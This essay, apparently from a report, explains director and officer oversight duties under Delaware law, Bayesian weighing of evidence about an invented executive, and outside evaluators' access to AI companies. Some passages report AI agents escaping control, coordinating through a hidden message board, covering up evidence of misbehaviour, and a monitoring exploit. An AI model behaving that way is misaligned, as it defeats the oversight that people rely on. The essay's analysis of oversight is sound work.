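Directors have a duty to find things out for themselves, whatever Altman told them. Delaware judges have largely defined that duty, because most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic.

The modern rule began with the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. He thought the case against Caremark's directors was weak and approved a modest settlement.

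Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable in two situations:

- They made no effort to set up any system for reporting to the board.
- They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

To hold directors liable for failed oversight, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. In a case about AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, the directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though that system had failed.

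*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims easier to bring. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received alarming test results for several years. Shareholders used their right to inspect company records and found no board committee on food safety, no regular board discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad results. Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants and that managers told directors about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because none of this was an effort by the board itself to monitor food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

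In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety, and managers reported on it when they chose to. The judge also let shareholders pursue a claim that directors had ignored the first crash as a warning. The case later settled for $237.5 million.

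The *McDonald's* decision of January 2023 extended the duty to executives. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for warning signs within their own area and report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so one who learns that a team has trained a dangerous model without a review and does not tell the directors may breach this duty, even if nobody on the board asked. Laster later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem.

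### Minutes that never mention safety

In *Marchand* and the Boeing case, shareholders pointed to board minutes that didn't mention safety. They argued that the minutes would have mentioned it if the board had a system for hearing about it. Boeing had handed over more than 630,000 pages, which made an innocent gap in the records less likely.

Suppose a board meets eight times over two years. The minutes of each meeting have a 70% chance of mentioning safety if the board has a system for hearing about it, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The probability that none of the eight sets of minutes mentions safety is 0.3^8, or about 1 in 15,000, with a system and 0.95^8, or about 66%, without one. If none does, the likelihood ratio is about 10,000 in favour of the board having no system.

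That ratio is far too high, because it assumes the meetings are independent. One secretary may have written all the minutes and recorded only votes. If this happens at 5% of boards that do have a system, the ratio falls to about 13. An investigator can check how fully the same minutes record other subjects. Two pages on office leases and nothing on safety would rule out this explanation.

Board minutes that don't mention listeria help to show that Blue Bell's board had no system for overseeing food safety. They also make it less likely that the directors knew of the contamination, because somebody would probably have written it down if they had heard about it. To be liable under *Marchand*, the directors had to know that they were making no effort to oversee food safety, not that the ice cream was contaminated.

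As in *Tellabs*, the court decided only whether the suit could continue, not whether the directors had failed. Blue Bell's directors settled in 2020, and no trial tested the shareholders' allegations. An investigator who cites the case as proof that a board was unaware of any problem its minutes don't mention claims more than the judges did.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company with a safety panel below the board. Blue Bell's manuals resemble OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft, since both were safety measures, and directors learned nothing from either unless a manager passed on the results. According to Toner, directors heard about the panel's decisions from Altman or by asking for documents. An investigator should therefore look for a rule requiring someone other than the chief executive to report the panel's decisions to the board, and for the reports themselves. At companies covered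 by California's SB 53, sharing staff disclosures with directors each quarter should leave some of this record.

A remark like Toner's, that she was "used to" the board not being informed, could hurt a director in a Delaware court because it suggests that she knew the board had no reliable source of information. Her response would then matter most. Toner asked for documents at least once, if Hagey's report is right, and later voted to dismiss the person the board depended on for information. No shareholder could have sued her, because the board of 2023 governed a non-profit, which has no shareholders.

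## Weighing the evidence together: a worked example

Investigators rarely find one document that settles what a chief executive knew. They usually have to combine several weak ones, each of which fits more than one explanation. Base rates and likelihood ratios also work for this, with any number of explanations.

Suppose a biology team at an AI company trained a model on pathogen data from April to June and skipped the safety review. An investigator wants to know where the chief executive stood on 30 June. The company and every number in the example are invented. There are four explanations:

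- **A:** She knew about the unreviewed model and approved it.
- **B:** She knew that the project existed but not that it was dangerous.
- **C:** She suspected something was wrong and avoided finding out.
- **D:** Her staff kept her uninformed.

The investigator has no reason to favour any of the four explanations, so gives each a 25% chance. Then three pieces of evidence turn up. Each figure in the table is the chance of finding that piece of evidence if that explanation is true.

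| Evidence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager below her approved the budget under a vague label | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two staff warnings addressed to her have no reply | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The board's minutes do not mention the project | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The budget is slightly more probable under D, because people who hide a project need a dull name for it. The warnings count most. Staff who were keeping her uninformed would probably have stopped the warnings from being sent, and an executive who thought the project harmless might well have answered them. We would expect silence from somebody who didn't want to know. The minutes favour D a little, because a chief executive who knows of a project sometimes tells the board.

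For each explanation, the investigator multiplies the starting chance by the three figures. For A, this gives 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, and for B, C and D it gives 0.035, 0.07 and 0.027. These add up to 0.162, and dividing each by that total gives about 19% for A, 22% for B, 43% for C and 17% for D.

As in the stolen jade falcon example, the most probable explanation is still more likely to be false than true. Here that explanation is C, wilful blindness. The chance that she knew the project existed (A or B) is only about 40%. A report stating that "the evidence points to wilful blindness" would correctly identify the most probable explanation but make it sound more likely than it is.

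### One message

Now suppose the investigator finds a message that the chief executive sent to the head of biology in early April, before any of the board meetings, saying "Keep it out of the board papers." The chance of finding this message might be 0.3 under A, since most people who approve something improper don't write it down. It might be 0.05 under B, because she would have had little reason to hide a project she thought harmless, and 0.1 under C. Under D it would be only 0.005, because she must have meant something else or somebody else must have used her account.

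Multiplying again gives about 50% for A, 10% for B, 39% for C and under 1% for D. The message almost rules out the explanation that she was uninformed, but it is much weaker evidence on whether she approved the project or looked away from it.

The investigator should then change the inputs and see what happens to the result.

| Inputs, with the message included | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
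| As above | 50% | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| D starts at 85%, the others at 5% each | 45% | 9% | 35% | 11% |
| The message has a chance of 0.15 under C, not 0.1 | 42% | 8% | 49% | 1% |
| "It" may have meant another item (0.3, 0.15, 0.2, 0.1) | 29% | 17% | 45% | 9% |
| D starts at 85%, and "it" may have meant another item | 12% | 7% | 19% | 62% |

A starting chance of 85% for D roughly matches OpenAI's record with its agents, though staff who hide a project are a different case. With that starting chance, the probability that she was uninformed would have been 77% before the message turned up.

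The conclusion that she was not simply uninformed holds under any one of these changes, but fails if D starts at 85% and "it" may also have meant another item. A small change in one guess is enough to overturn the conclusion that she approved the project. So the investigator's next job is to find out what "it" referred to. The message she was replying to would probably show this, and would be more useful than another month spent on the budget.

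### Knowing how the story ended

The inputs can be wrong, and the best-known reason is hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings (*Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, 1975). Students who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Groups told other endings also rated theirs as more probable than the uninformed students did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still rated it too high.

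Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) found the same thing in judgments of fault. Participants were asked about a city's decision on whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Both groups had the same evidence about the risk, but 24% of those judging in advance thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought it was negligent for not paying. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

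In the invented case, an investigator who knows that the model later caused harm will find the two warnings glaring, and may halve the 0.2 in the table, reasoning that no uninformed executive's office could have failed to act on them. That alone cuts D from 17% to 9% before the message appears. It is safer to have someone who doesn't know the outcome estimate the figures, as with rereading an old report.

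California's lawsuit against OpenAI carries this risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These claims may be right, since on-call staff had seen agents using a hidden message board two weeks earlier. But only evidence from before 11 July can show that the attack was foreseeable.

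The complaint is also less specific about knowledge than its language suggests. It accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards, but that is not an allegation that OpenAI knew of the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble, which leaves open whether OpenAI noticed them. Drew Pusateri replied for OpenAI that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may make OpenAI look less to blame, but if the labs identified the problem before July, it also helps the state argue that the problem was foreseeable.

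### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a newspaper reports that "employees repeatedly warned the chief executive", and the investigator adds the article as a fourth piece of evidence. If the reporter was describing the same two warnings, the article is not new evidence. Treating it as new, with the same likelihoods, would raise C from 43% to 59% and lower D from 17% to 6%.

People make this mistake even when they can see how the information reached them. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid participants to estimate an unknown number from several reports. When the reports partly repeated one shared signal, many participants treated them as independent and moved their estimates too far.

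The worked example contains a version of the same error. If the chief executive told the head of biology in early April to keep the project out of the board's papers, and the head of biology obeyed, then the minutes would not mention it whichever explanation is true. Once the investigator has the message, the project's absence from the minutes is no longer separate evidence. Leaving the minutes out of the calculation raises A from 50% to 57% and lowers C from 39% to 33%. The mistake is easy to miss because the minutes were good evidence until the message was found.

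### Judging by the harm

The worse an outcome is, the more willing people are to believe that someone intended or foresaw it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman (*Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, 2003). A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits. Of those who heard this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

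James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter then asked about knowledge in *The Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (2010). People agreed more strongly that the chairman knew the programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help it, though in each story he had heard the same kind of forecast from the same person.

An investigator can check for this by imagining that the pathogen model turned out to be useless. The two warnings, the budget and the minutes would be the same, so the chance that the chief executive knew should be the same too. If it feels lower, the harm has influenced the investigator's estimate. The harm matters when deciding what should happen to her, which is a separate judgement.

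### Should anyone put numbers on this?

Many lawyers and investigators would object to this calculation. Nobody has measured how often chief executives leave warnings unanswered, so the 0.7 in the table is a guess. Multiplying guesses produces a figure like 43% that looks like a measurement.

The starting chances are arbitrary too. An investigator who started with two explanations, "uninformed" (D) and "not uninformed", might give each 50% and then divide the second among A, B and C. The same three pieces of evidence would then make D the leading explanation, at 38%, with C at 32%, only because the possibilities were listed differently. The list may also be incomplete. For example, the head of biology may have told her it was a different project, which is partly B and partly D.

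Laurence Tribe, a law professor, argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that numbers lead people to neglect whatever is hard to quantify, such as a witness's credibility. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case in which a defence expert had led jurors through a calculation of this kind. The judges thought the calculation distracted the jury from its proper task.

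These are good reasons not to publish "50%" as a finding, but weaker reasons not to do the calculation. An investigator who writes "she probably knew" has guessed at the same things without showing the guesses. Verbal estimates are also vaguer than they look. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his colleagues had jointly approved an estimate that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds each had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

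The calculation is most useful for finding out which guess matters most. In the invented case, the result depends heavily on the meaning of "it" and hardly at all on the budget, which isn't obvious from reading the file. It is reasonable to publish a range, the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would change it. With only two documents and a rumour, the calculation is probably not worth doing.

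### How sure one has to be

How much proof is enough depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If acting against an innocent person does harm F and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above F ÷ (F + M). For example, if asking an unnecessary question does 1 unit of harm and missing a hidden project does 49, asking is worthwhile when the probability is above 2%. If a board thinks that wrongly removing a good chief executive is twice as bad as wrongly keeping a bad one, it should remove her only when the probability is above about 67%.

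In the invented case, the serious accusation is that she approved the project (A) or looked away from it (C). The message raised the chance of that from 62% to 89%.

| Decision | Standard | Before the message (62%) | After the message (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her questions | Invented threshold of 2% | Enough | Enough |
| Remove her | Invented threshold of 67% | Not quite enough | Enough |
| Hold her liable in a civil suit | More probable than not | Enough, but only just | Enough |
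| Convict her | Beyond reasonable doubt | Far from enough | Doubtful |

Courts don't define reasonable doubt as a number. When C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed US federal judges for a 1982 article on burdens of proof, their answers averaged about 90%, with wide disagreement. The 89% also depends on its inputs, and would fall to 80% if D started at 85%. If a prosecutor had to prove that she approved the project, and could not rely on wilful blindness, the probability would be about 50%.

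The civil standard also needs care because a probability above 50% isn't always enough to establish liability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, but hardly anybody thinks the organisers should win a lawsuit against that person. Likewise, even if chief executives knew of 60% of hidden projects, that base rate alone would be a reason to investigate whether this one knew, but not to hold her liable.

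Removal is the exception, because a board does not have to prove that the chief executive knew. Directors can dismiss a chief executive for running a company in which two warnings about a pathogen model went unanswered, because that is a fault under all four explanations. They should still say which reason they acted on.

Questioning the chief executive takes little effort, but she learns from the first question what the investigator suspects, so it makes sense to copy the messages before anyone speaks to her.

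### Who can get the message

The decisive evidence in the invented case was one line in an internal chat, and few outsiders could have obtained it.

Courts have the strongest powers. Once a civil suit is past its early stages, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Some officials can compel documents before suing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, issued a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of them all. Pusateri told the Associated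 Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

If its description is right, the state has little evidence of what any executive knew, because external communications show only what OpenAI told other people. The internal messages would matter more, and the lawsuit lets Bonta ask a judge for them.

Legislatures can also issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. They normally do this through a committee, so a letter from individual members, such as Representative Casar's to OpenAI, can't compel an answer. A committee can grant a witness immunity in exchange for testimony, as Congress did with John Poindexter, but this may undermine a later prosecution. A legislature that mainly wants to know what happened might accept that risk.

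Shareholders of a Delaware company can inspect its records if they have a proper purpose, which is how Blue Bell's investors obtained the board's minutes. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and it now mainly covers formal records such as minutes and the papers that directors received. A shareholder who wants more has to meet a demanding test. In the invented case, shareholders would see board papers that don't mention the project, but they usually couldn't get the message explaining why it was left out.

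Outside auditors work under contract, so they cannot compel anything, and a company that dislikes their questions can replace them. But they can refuse to sign, and a missing signature is hard to hide from investors. Companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, though the accord is voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the company

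Evaluators with employee-like access could, in principle, come across the message without a subpoena. They are on site before anything goes wrong, and they see ordinary work as well as the documents a company selects after a scandal. What they can do with their findings depends on their contracts, which vary considerably.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
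|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its written reasoning | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
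| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

METR (2026) itself disclosed the June restriction. In the second arrangement, OpenAI received the full 61-page report while the public got the summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Among other things, the evaluators found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored.

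Anthropic's terms are the most generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. They cannot access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Other evaluators have less generous terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

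OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, for using what employees tell assessors and for timing publication. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

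None of this is aimed at what executives knew. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thinks the programme falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, whose group found the wiki posts, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

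Without access to Slack, an assessor would have to hear about the invented chief executive's message from somebody who had seen it. Suppose the head of biology told Apollo about it. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. A careful reader might learn something from that disclosure, but probably not the content of the message.

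Even with better access, the volume of material is a problem. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the six-day review of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents helping to analyse the material often missed key details or were wrong. Records can also be incomplete. METR argued in October that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

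At Anthropic, METR could publish what it learned of such a message, since an instruction to keep a project from the board concerns the company's practices. But privileged information is excluded, so a chief executive who wanted to hide a project from METR might send the instruction through the company's lawyers. An evaluator who is there by agreement has to accept a doubtful claim of privilege, which a judge could examine and reject.
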